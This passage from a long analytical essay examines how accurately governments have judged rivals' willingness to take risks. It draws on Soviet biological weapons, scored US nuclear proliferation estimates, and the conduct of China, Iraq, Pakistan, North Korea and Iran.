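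The programme was dangerous. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation that disproved it. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been during the day and compared the map with weather records. Most had been in a narrow band downwind of a military microbiology facility on 2 April, and livestock had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

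Soviet officials might have thought their plants were safe before the accident, but they knew otherwise afterwards and kept expanding the programme through the 1980s. This is the best evidence in the three cases of a real willingness to accept bad odds, though it is ambiguous. The state moved anthrax production to a more remote site in Kazakhstan, which suggests some concern about another accident or another scandal. The people who died were also ordinary residents, and officials could hide the cause, so the officials may have been callous about other people's lives rather than willing to take risks themselves.

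Many of them also seem to have believed the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had taken a secret American programme for granted. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found old facilities in disrepair or converted to other uses. According to Alibek, his superiors still wanted a report that the Americans had a programme.

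Moscow had some grounds for suspecting that the United States was cheating. In 1975 a Senate inquiry learned that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin in defiance of President Nixon's order to destroy such material. Garthoff writes that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American biological weapons programme. If Soviet leaders believed those reports, the United States had made obeying the treaty look riskier. It is uncertain how much the reports influenced them, and the belief was convenient for institutes that depended on the Soviet programme for money. Alibek's account of the 1991 report suggests that some officials would have kept claiming that America was cheating no matter what they found.

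If Soviet officials sincerely thought they were keeping up with a secret rival, Western governments misjudged what Moscow believed was at stake. They probably also misjudged how risky cheating seemed to Moscow, which could expect to avoid being caught because the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. They may also have underrated how much accident risk Soviet officials would accept in the years after the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, at least when other people bore it.

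### Why assuming caution is a poor correction

Someone who thinks that governments usually overrate their rivals' recklessness might be tempted to mark every estimate down. This could make the estimates right on average and still leave them badly wrong in the most dangerous cases. Imagine 100 occasions on which a rival could take a large gamble. On 80 it feels secure and has a 5% chance of gambling, and on 20 it fears a serious loss and has a 30% chance. The average is

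0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

An analyst who always puts the risk at 10% will be well calibrated overall, but will underestimate it threefold whenever the rival is afraid. Estimates based on a rival's behavior in calmer times are least reliable when the rival thinks it is losing something by waiting, as in 1962 and 1973.

Raising every estimate of a rival's willingness to take risks would be just as wrong. These three cases are famous because the rival surprised everyone, so they can't show how often analysts underrate risk-taking. Kent said his office's estimates had correctly predicted what a foreign government would do in hundreds of cases, and few people study those. An analyst in September 1962 would have gained more by asking narrower questions: what Khrushchev expected to happen to Cuba without the missiles, and how likely he thought the Americans were to find the missiles before they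 were ready to use.

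## How accurate have estimates of rival nuclear programmes been?

Several researchers have checked claims like Sherman Kent's by counting the successes as well as the failures among estimates of nuclear programmes. In two famous failures, the United States raced against a rival that was much further behind than Americans believed.

### Germany and the first atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb drove the early American work on one. In early 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and that June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, settled for a modest programme of reactor research. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project to build a bomb that summer, so the full-scale American effort began at about the time Germany decided against one.

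The Allies did not find this out for more than two years. A unit of scientists and soldiers called the Alsos Mission followed the invading armies, and in November 1944 it found documents in Strasbourg that convinced its members Germany would never get the bomb. This account of the mission comes from *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues on Vince Houghton's history *The Nuclear Spies*.

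Earlier signs had suggested that Germany was not building a bomb. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages without finding good evidence of a bomb programme, and German scientists were still publishing on subjects that American censors had closed. General Leslie Groves, who ran both the Manhattan Project and its intelligence work, attributed the lack of evidence to German secrecy and the publications to deception, as did his colleagues. Analysts who treat both silence and openness as signs of a bomb cannot be reassured by anything a rival publishes.

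Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers, thinks these errors were reasonable. The insurance argument for worst-case planning works better here than in most cases, because the Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime. But responding to the false alarm did take resources and put lives at risk. Between October 1942 and February 1944, the Allies launched three commando raids and sent 140 bombers against Norway's supply of heavy water, a material that the German reactor research needed. In December 1944, a month after the Strasbourg discovery, an American agent with a pistol attended a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich and decided not to kill him.

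The Manhattan Project carried on. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Timothy McDonnell, another reviewer, writes that a possible future conflict with the Soviet Union quickly became the main reason for the work. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left at the end of 1944, but hardly anyone followed him.

American officials then made the opposite error about the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, as the war ended US intelligence thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. Groves had admired German science and looked down on Soviet science, and his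 errors fit those opinions better than they fit a general habit of exaggerating enemies.

### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, the United States forecast that the Soviets would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when they actually had only four. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, but by September 1961 the United States had used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

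The analysts had projected what Soviet factories could produce. But the first Soviet intercontinental missile was huge and slow to fuel, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one and meanwhile deploy shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions. They came closer on the intercontinental missiles, though they did relatively poorly on the shorter-range ones.

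The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As in the German case, a mistaken belief about a rival helped start a build-up that continued after the belief was corrected. Leaders could also ignore intelligence in the other direction. McDonnell notes that in the later 1960s President Johnson and Robert McNamara limited the American arsenal even though forecasts showed the Soviet Union catching up.

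### Scoring the forecasts

*Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (Friedman, 2013) points out that the US agencies hold inquiries into famous failures but have never scored their own work systematically. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (2016) recounts an early attempt to do so, led by Kent and his deputy, Abbot Smith. Smith admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that when people asked for the score, his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing".

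In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored the accuracy of seven National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966. He identified 253 judgements about whether a country intended to seek nuclear weapons, then dropped 54 that used words such as "might" or "could", since no outcome could prove them wrong. He counted a judgement as correct if it gave an event odds above 50% and the event happened within the time frame, usually ten years, or if it gave odds below 50% and the event did not happen in that time.

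Close to 80% of the remaining 199 judgements were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over time. It was 39% in the 1957 estimate, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Miller's online appendix also separates predictions that a country would seek the bomb from predictions that it would not:

| Estimates | Predictions of seeking the bomb | Share correct | Predictions of not seeking it | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
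| 1957–58 | 32 | 44% | 11 | 64% |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 84% | 105 | 88% |

In 1957–58 the analysts raised 18 false alarms and missed four cases. They scored 49% overall, while answering "no" every time would have scored 58%. In the 1960s they scored 87%, compared with 64% for always answering "no". By then, missed cases (13) outnumbered false alarms (8).

Accuracy improved most for countries that the agencies had singled out in 1958 as intelligence targets. For these, Miller calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts' score improved from 0.52 to 0.065.

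Miller tests several explanations for the improvement and concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. President Kennedy gave the spread of nuclear weapons more attention, but accuracy had already risen before he took office. New spy satellites mostly photographed different nuclear programmes from the ones on which the estimates had improved, and photographs reveal little about intentions. The analysts had not become vaguer either, because the share of untestable statements was no higher in the 1960s. Later histories of West Germany suggest that their reasoning was also mostly right. They saw that doubts about American protection would tempt Bonn towards a bomb, and that fear of the Soviet reaction would hold it back.

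The 199 judgements are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover some countries repeatedly. West Germany, Japan and India account for 58 of them.

### How many states, and how fast

Jonas Schneider's chapter *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation* is more critical of the agencies. It compares 12 declassified US assessments from 1957 to 1991 with what happened. Eight strongly overestimated the number of states that would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and one had no net error. Schneider agrees with Miller that the assessments were poor in the 1950s and much better in the 1960s, but finds that the overestimates returned in the mid-1970s.

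Schneider's explanation is that when analysts lacked good evidence of what a government wanted, they relied on its technical ability instead. A high-level review in 1985 said much the same about recent estimates, whose straight-line projections gave the spread of the bomb "an air of technological inevitability". Estimates in the 1960s were more accurate because most of the countries of concern were American allies, where diplomats and agents could find out what leaders intended. From the 1970s, most were developing countries where Americans had fewer contacts.

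In an appendix, Miller scores the 1974 estimate as 89% correct, while Schneider counts it among the alarmist ones. Both can be right. Suppose two of 30 countries will seek the bomb, and an estimate predicts that those two and three others will. The estimate is right about 27 of the 30 countries, or 90%, but it predicts two and a half times as many nuclear programmes as there will be.

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass seems to contradict Schneider more directly. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he reported that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, with Iraq in 2003 a major exception. The article does not give the counts behind these figures, and such a ratio can depend on very few cases. For example, if 500 estimates included 30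 underestimates and three overestimates, reclassifying three correct estimates as overestimates would halve the ratio.

Schneider asks how many states will want the bomb, while Bollfrass's figures largely concern the progress of particular programmes. Describing what a country has already built is easier than predicting what its leaders will decide. An agency could overestimate how many states will seek the bomb, expecting six when only three do, and also underestimate how fast those three will progress, expecting them to take ten years when they take seven.

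Some conflict remains, because Schneider also thinks that a focus on equipment makes analysts expect bombs too soon. Whether estimates are too early or too late may depend on the question analysts ask. Estimates of how quickly a country could build a bomb once it decided to tend to be too short, because running a weapons programme is harder than having the equipment. But analysts can expect a secretive state's first test too late, because they may not know about a decision or a facility. In August 1964, according to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*, the CIA knew that a Chinese test site would be ready within two months, but thought China would lack the material for a bomb until mid-1965. It assumed the material would be plutonium from one small reactor, but the bomb China tested that October used uranium.

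### India and Argentina

Estimates can be too high or too low even for a single country. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass examined the full assessments that American, British and West German agencies gave their leaders on India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. A minority were clear overestimates. The expectation of an arms race contributed to some of the overestimates for India, but not to those for Argentina.

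India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. Analysts had mostly expected India to build weapons only if China seemed likely to attack or Pakistan started its own programme. They had also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test surprised them, they overcorrected and expected India to build an arsenal soon, but India did not decide to build one until 1989.

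India also shows how much an estimate's measured accuracy depends on definitions. In October 1964 the US agencies put the chances at "better than even" that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. Schneider counts this as an overestimate, because India built no arsenal for decades. Someone who counted the 1974 test as the start of a weapons programme might judge the estimate more accurate. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. That forecast was literally correct but not much use, because the test came five years and four months later.

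British and American agencies were mostly right to doubt that Argentina had a weapons programme, but their assessments did not report its secret uranium enrichment plant until Argentina announced it in 1983. In a US estimate the following year, analysts failed to notice that Argentina had abandoned much of its nuclear programme. West German intelligence made few mistakes, partly because it rarely made predictions.

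Bollfrass found that more information helped analysts describe a country's equipment but did not reliably help them judge its intentions. Yet Schneider partly credits the success of estimates in the 1960s to better reporting on intentions. Perhaps such reporting helps most when leaders have made up their minds. India's leaders were undecided for long periods, so even a well-placed spy might have found no decision to report.

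### Forecasts that defeat themselves

An alarming forecast can turn out wrong because governments act on it. Suppose ten states each have a 50% chance of seeking the bomb, and outside pressure halves that chance. A sound forecast made before the pressure began would be five states, but only two or three would go ahead, so the forecast would look too high by a factor of about two.

In 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned President Johnson that if India and Japan answered China's bomb with their own, the spread might be unstoppable. Johnson eventually gave priority to the agreement that became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. After India's 1974 test, two government papers warned of a chain reaction, and Washington brought the main nuclear exporters together to agree common rules. Nicholas Miller's doctoral research, as described by Brown University,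 found that from 1976 the United States held back South Korea and Taiwan, among others, by making its support conditional on their giving up the bomb. The 1974 estimate that Taiwan would "probably" build a bomb by the mid-1980s may therefore have been right about where Taiwan was heading before the United States intervened.

Schneider says that his results survive a control for this effect, but the chapter does not explain how the control works. A better answer is that American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons was weak in the late 1950s, when the forecasts were worst, and that the agencies had revised their own judgements by 1960, well before the treaty. Miller also counted a prediction as correct if the state sought the bomb, even if American pressure stopped the programme halfway. The objection is strongest for the mid-1970s and for West Germany, which came under American pressure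 in the 1960s, but it does not explain the failed predictions about Canada or Belgium.

The Gilpatric committee's forecast was also much gloomier than the intelligence agencies' own. Their 1964 estimate firmly predicted only one new nuclear weapons state, India, so the new policy could have proved little of it wrong.

In an arms race, a forecast can seem more accurate than it was because it helped cause the buildup it predicted. If a government expects 500 enemy missiles and builds 1,000 of its own, the rival has a new reason to build.

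### What the scores reveal about willingness to take risks

Analysts can forecast that a state will seek nuclear weapons without judging it to be reckless. In the 1950s, US analysts repeatedly and wrongly thought that Canada intended to seek them, but did not consider Canadians reckless. Seeking the bomb brings risks, such as sanctions or a preventive attack, so each forecast includes a guess about how a government weighs them. But a false alarm alone does not show whether analysts overrated how much the government wanted the bomb, how much it feared its neighbours, how sure it was of escaping detection, or how much danger it would accept.

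Most of the countries that Miller scored were allies or neutrals. He found no significant difference in how often the agencies raised false alarms about adversaries and other countries, after controlling for regime type, security threats and several other factors. The agencies were significantly less likely to miss an adversary's intentions. This is some evidence against the idea that hostility inflates forecasts, but the adversaries were mainly China, Egypt and the Warsaw Pact states, which account for only a few dozen judgements.

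Overestimating a rival's weapons can lead an observer to underestimate its tolerance for risk. When Khrushchev threatened war over Berlin, an American who expected him to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years could believe that he was acting from growing strength. He had almost none at the time, so his threats were either a bluff or a much larger gamble than they appeared.

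## Have new nuclear powers been as reckless as predicted?

A government can correctly forecast that a rival will build the bomb and still misjudge what the rival will do with it. Heisbourg recalls in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that in the early 1960s, many people expected somebody to use nuclear weapons in a world with nuclear free agents such as "unpredictable Red China". Nobody has used them in war since 1945. But not using them is a low standard for caution, and several new nuclear powers have met it while taking other large risks.

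In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument for expecting caution from new nuclear powers. He thought nuclear weapons would make nearly any ruler careful, because even a small chance of losing a few cities outweighs almost anything a ruler could win. Gavin notes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that Jervis and others also doubted that many political goals were worth a nuclear war, though few strategists welcomed the spread of the bomb as Waltz did.

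Scott Sagan answered Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). Sagan argued that military organisations, which handle the weapons, follow routines and their own interests. In his view, they tend to favour preventive war, may leave weapons exposed to a surprise attack, and have accidents. He expected these problems to be worse where civilians have little control over the army. His argument doesn't require a reckless leader, so a record of cautious leaders would not refute it.

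### China

Some of the fear of China came from Mao Zedong's words. In November 1957 he told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He said this "would not be that bad" because imperialism would be gone and the population would grow back.

In the translated text, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), Mao also calls the prospect "very scary". He was talking about a war that the imperialists would force on China, and he wanted to use every means to secure fifteen years of peace, in which he hoped Chinese industry would overtake Britain's. So the remark was about how bad the losses would be, not a liking for long odds. It may also have been feigned indifference of the kind described in the first section, since Mao said China had only grenades.

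Khrushchev apparently thought China talked loudly because it had no nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he told the American envoy Averell Harriman that whoever lacked them "was the one who shouted the loudest", and that a nuclear-armed China would be more restrained.

Harriman had come partly to ask whether Moscow would help stop the Chinese programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show how seriously President Kennedy took the idea. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA in January 1963 that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options including sabotage, a blockade and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target, though their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. In September a son of Taiwan's leader proposed commando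 raids, and Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

Kennedy had no thorough analysis of what China would do with a bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote one in October 1963, but Kennedy probably never saw it. Johnson reasoned that American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America, so major Chinese aggression might provoke an attack that destroyed China's small nuclear force. He thought China wanted the bomb as a deterrent, would stay prudent, and was "exceedingly unlikely" to use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. His one caveat was that Beijing might overestimate the bomb's psychological effect and take more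 risks in small military probes.

The US intelligence agencies had reached a similar view that July, expecting China to become more assertive without accepting "significantly greater military risks". The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau objected in a footnote that the two parts of this judgement seemed contradictory. But a government can talk more boldly without taking much greater military risks.

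In April 1964 Johnson also studied a preventive strike. He thought it would gain four or five years at most, might provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases, and might miss important sites because intelligence was so poor. The intelligence was even worse than he realized. American analysts wrongly placed a plutonium reactor at Baotou, and Johnson himself described the plant at Lanzhou as "possibly incompleteable" when it had already produced uranium enriched enough for a bomb.

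President Lyndon Johnson decided against a unilateral attack on China, which tested its bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. Burr and Richelson conclude that the forecasts of a cautious China were far more accurate than the fears of Kennedy and Bundy.

The pledge alone is weak evidence of restraint, because a promise is easy to make. The small size of China's arsenal is better evidence. At the end of the 1990s, 35 years after its first test, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, far too few to disarm an enemy. Poverty and technical trouble may partly explain this restraint, which has not lasted. By American estimates, China had more than 600 warheads by the mid-2020s and was quickly building more.

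The strongest evidence against the view that China was cautious is its 1969 attack on Soviet troops. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 men. China had few ways to deliver a nuclear weapon to a Soviet city, while the Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal. In August, according to Burr and Richelson, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces, though it is uncertain whether Moscow meant to act. Mao took the threat seriously enough that Chinese leaders left Beijing in October, and China entered talks.

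Robert Johnson partly anticipated China's 1969 attack on Soviet troops. His State Department study, quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), predicted "relatively low-level border wars", although he had in mind clashes involving the United States. Many historians believe Mao intended a limited blow to discourage Soviet pressure after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and that the strength of the Soviet reaction surprised him. If so, he misjudged the odds. But few governments would deliberately kill a superpower's soldiers for that purpose, and anyone who assumed in early 1969 that China was generally "risk-averse" would have been badly wrong.

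### Iraq

In *Blasts from the Past*, Gavin calls the China of 1964 a "far more terrifying" threat than Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and argues that the George W. Bush administration ignored the lessons of that time. Saddam never got the bomb, so no one can compare his conduct as a nuclear power with the predictions. However, recordings of his private meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, show what he hoped to do with a bomb.

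*The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (Brands, 2011) describes a meeting of Baath Party officials on 27 March 1979, shortly before Saddam became president. Saddam said that Iraq would get a nuclear weapon from its Soviet friends and use it to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats, so that Iraq could fight a "patient war" of attrition for the land that Arab states had lost in 1967. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes, and that his views give grounds for "both pessimism and alarm".

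Saddam's plan was brutal, but it was instrumentally rational if his assumptions held. Suppose he values the land at 50 and puts the loss from an Israeli nuclear strike at 1,000. Without a bomb, he thinks that war carries a 20% chance of such a strike. Attacking is then worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −160.

If a bomb of his own cuts the chance to 2%, attacking is worth

0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = +29.

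His risk tolerance is the same in both cases, but with the bomb he would start a war he would otherwise avoid. So an observer can correctly judge that a leader is rational and deterrable, yet wrongly conclude that nuclear weapons won't make him more dangerous. The 2% may also be unrealistic, since Israel might have used its weapons anyway if it were losing territory.

Saddam may have been boasting at the 1979 party meeting, and his remarks did not amount to a war plan. They are still better evidence than Mao's speech, because Saddam was not addressing foreigners.

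Saddam Hussein's conduct in 1991 was mixed. He had invaded Kuwait and refused to leave even though a much stronger coalition had gathered against him. During the war he fired about 40 missiles at Israel, none with a chemical warhead, although he had chemical weapons. Washington had warned him of severe consequences if he used them. Deterrence probably worked, though he may have been saving the weapons in case the coalition marched on Baghdad.

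Charles Duelfer, who led the search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam no longer had significant stockpiles. Saddam wanted to end the economic sanctions and keep the ability to restart his programmes later. He regarded Iran as the main threat, and believed that chemical weapons had saved him in the 1980–88 war with Iran and helped keep the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. He therefore had a reason to leave Iran unsure whether he still had such weapons, while trying to persuade the United Nations that he had none. American analysts interpreted his behaviour as evasion and inferred that he was hiding weapons.

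Saddam misread Washington too. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), he assumed after 1991 that inspectors would make a few visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave. Other governments expected much the same. *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (Duelfer and Dyson, 2011) draws on interviews with captured Iraqi leaders and treats the two countries' images of each other as both a cause and an effect of such mistakes. *The Icarus Trap*, a War on the Rocks review of Steve Coll's history *The Achilles Trap*, calls the book the best version yet of the argument that these errors contributed to a spiral that ended in invasion.

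Whether Saddam Hussein was reckless is a separate question from whether Iraq had the stockpiles it was wrongly thought to have. The Bush administration warned that he might give weapons to terrorists. In October 2002 the CIA told Congress that he seemed to be stopping short of attacking the United States with chemical or biological weapons, but might become much less restrained if he thought an American invasion was inevitable. The United States then invaded, but this did not test the CIA's forecast because Saddam had no such weapons to use.

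### Pakistan at Kargil

Pakistan's actions in 1999 somewhat resembled Saddam's "patient war", on a smaller scale. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter and spring, Pakistani troops, some posing as local militants, secretly occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and fought to retake the posts. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. Most estimates of the death toll are around 1,000 or more.

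S. Paul Kapur, in *Dangerous Deterrent* (2007), argues that nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to challenge the territorial status quo, because India would hesitate to widen a war against a nuclear-armed neighbour and foreign governments would rush to stop the fighting. Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, in *Fearful Symmetry* (2005), stress that these weapons also kept the 1999 Kargil conflict small. India did not send its troops or aircraft across the Line of Control, although doing so would have made its campaign easier.

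These arguments are compatible, because a weapon that makes a large war less likely can make a small one look safer to start. Pakistan's army had considered similar operations before the tests, and India had seized the nearby Siachen Glacier in 1984, so the bomb may have made an old idea look feasible. The planners also seem to have badly underestimated India's reaction, and foreign governments pressed Pakistan to withdraw instead of helping it keep its gains. This suggests that the planners misjudged the risks as well as being inclined to take them.

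Kargil fits Sagan's theory better than Waltz's. A small group of generals designed the operation, and Sharif and the army still disagree about how much he knew. A defender of Waltz could reply that both governments stopped well short of a larger war, but the caution Waltz expected should have kept them from fighting over mountain posts a year after their nuclear tests.

### North Korea and Iran

Origins, a history magazine, compares American alarm in 1963 with the later alarm over North Korea, which first tested a nuclear device in 2006. In 2017, as North Korean missiles came within range of American cities, Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said Kim Jong Un was not a rational person. H. R. McMaster, then national security adviser, asked how classical deterrence theory could apply to such a brutal regime. That October, Yong Suk Lee, a senior CIA official for Korea, said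 publicly that Kim wanted to rule for a long time and die in his own bed, and would not simply wake up one day and attack Los Angeles.

Brutality at home is poor evidence for McMaster's worry. A ruler who kills rivals to stay in power presumably values that power highly, and a nuclear war would end his rule.

But a ruler who wants to survive can still do a lot of harm below the level of nuclear war. In 2010 an international investigation concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later that year North Korea shelled an inhabited island. In a National Intelligence Estimate released in 2023, US intelligence agencies judged that Kim would most likely keep using his arsenal for coercion until 2030, perhaps with limited conventional attacks, and was much less likely to try to seize territory.

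Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so its record can show only how its leaders respond to costs. The historian Bernard Lewis argued in 2006 that some of them held apocalyptic beliefs, and that the prospect of mutual destruction would tempt rather than deter them. US intelligence agencies disagreed, judging in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 under international pressure and that a "cost-benefit approach" guided its decisions. Ayatollah Khomeini's acceptance of a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988, which he compared to drinking poison, was earlier evidence for this view.

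In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists, and the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It responded to the United States by striking an American air base in Qatar, but gave enough advance warning that nobody died. Leaders who welcomed destruction would not have given that warning. A ceasefire followed within about a day of the strike.

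Iran had nevertheless taken a serious risk before the war. It had enriched uranium close to weapons grade, which alarmed two stronger enemies, but had not built a weapon that could deter them. It had also attacked Israel directly twice in 2024. An analyst who inferred from the "cost-benefit approach" that Iran would avoid provoking an attack would have underestimated the danger its leaders accepted, or at least misjudged how much danger they saw.

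Some commentary still treats adversaries as either rational or irrational. Manara Magazine's *Israel Iran and Nuclear War Part II* (2026) distinguishes rational attackers, whom Israel can deter by threatening unacceptable retaliation, from irrational ones. This distinction omits governments that weigh costs but misjudge them.

Modern Diplomacy's *Reason And Existence* (2025) argued after the war that the nuclear threat from Iran remained and would need further pre-emptive attention. After more strikes, Iran's government may conclude that it needs a weapon, or that trying again to build one is hopeless. Its restraint in June 2025 is a poor guide to how it would act in a war in which it expected to be overthrown, because it would then have little more to lose by escalating.

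### Before and after the bomb

If nuclear weapons embolden states, states should take more risks after testing them. The three states in this section that tested nuclear weapons had all taken large risks before their first tests.

| State and first test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Fought American troops in Korea, 1950–53; attacked India, 1962 | Ambushed Soviet troops, 1969; invaded Vietnam, 1979 |
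| Pakistan, 1998 | Sent infiltrators into Indian-held Kashmir, which led to war, 1965 | Seized posts near Kargil, 1999 |
| North Korea, 2006 | Sent commandos to kill South Korea's president, 1968; bombed an airliner with 115 people aboard, 1987 | Shelled a South Korean island, 2010 |

The table includes only dramatic events, so it can't be used to calculate rates. Its dates also make the comparison too favorable for Pakistan, which could probably have assembled a weapon years before it tested one. Still, the table suggests that observers should not attribute risk-taking to nuclear weapons if it began before a state acquired them. States in dangerous rivalries are more likely to want nuclear weapons, so simply counting their later disputes will overstate how much the weapons provoke conflict.

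In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009), Michael Horowitz studied how experience with nuclear weapons affects militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to wars. He examined whether the target of a challenge responded with military action of its own, and found that new nuclear states were more prone to this kind of escalation than experienced ones. The finding supports some extra worry about a state's first years with the bomb, but suggests that the worry should fade as the state gains experience.

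*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states. Earlier work had implied that they were millions of times less likely. Pairs in which only one state had the bomb had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller thought nuclear states developed wider interests after getting the bomb. They did not find that weak states were using it as a shield to attack stronger ones, which was roughly Saddam's plan.

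There are too few data on war to support strong claims either way. Suppose hostile pairs of states without nuclear weapons go to war in 1% of years, and researchers have 100 years of observations for comparable nuclear pairs. Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, the chance of observing no war would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The absence of war would therefore be weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent it, and one conflict like Kargil can change the result.

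How recklessly a nuclear power behaves may depend more on its type of regime than on the age of its arsenal. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of autocracy start military disputes. Civilian regimes in which other elites could hold the leader to account were about as peaceful as democracies. Personalist regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and the security forces, started more disputes, as did military juntas.

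Weeks's finding gives some support to people who worried about Saddam, Mao or Kim, but it doesn't show that such leaders enjoy risk. Officials who fear a dictator may tell him that his plan will work, so it seems less risky to him. He may also expect to stay in power after a defeat, as Saddam did in 1991, so he has less to lose. Weeks's results cover mostly conventional disputes, and a personalist ruler who could survive losing a province might be much more careful about a war that would kill him.

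### A double standard?

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists, thought Western experts judged new nuclear powers by a standard they didn't apply to their own countries. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), he examined four common claims about poorer countries: that they could not afford the bomb, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lacked the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and that their governments were too immature to be trusted. He argued that each claim also applied to the established nuclear powers. The United States had spent vast sums on nuclear weapons while some of its citizens were poor, had suffered serious nuclear accidents, and had made nuclear threats. He thought Western writers were projecting such problems onto foreigners, whom they imagined as impulsive or fanatical.

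The American debate about China partly supports him. In September and October 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and urged an attack on China's nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson report that in 1965 US Navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, although China would not have a missile for it until years later. A Chinese observer who knew of these proposals would have had grounds to call the Americans reckless.

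But Sagan's pessimism does not depend on a double standard, because his evidence of dangerous accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) came mainly from the American military, and he expected other organisations to fail in similar ways. Some differences between new and established arsenals are also real. A new arsenal may be small, vulnerable to attack and without modern locks on its weapons, whoever owns it.

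American policy was also less selective than Gusterson's argument might suggest. Gavin shows that in the 1960s Washington worked hard to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, sometimes alongside Moscow, and that advisers even considered coercing France and Britain into giving up theirs. Prejudice against non-Western governments was therefore not Washington's only motive. But it feared a West German bomb more because of how Moscow and the rest of Europe would react than because it thought leaders in Bonn were mad, so Gusterson's point about the language of irrationality still holds.

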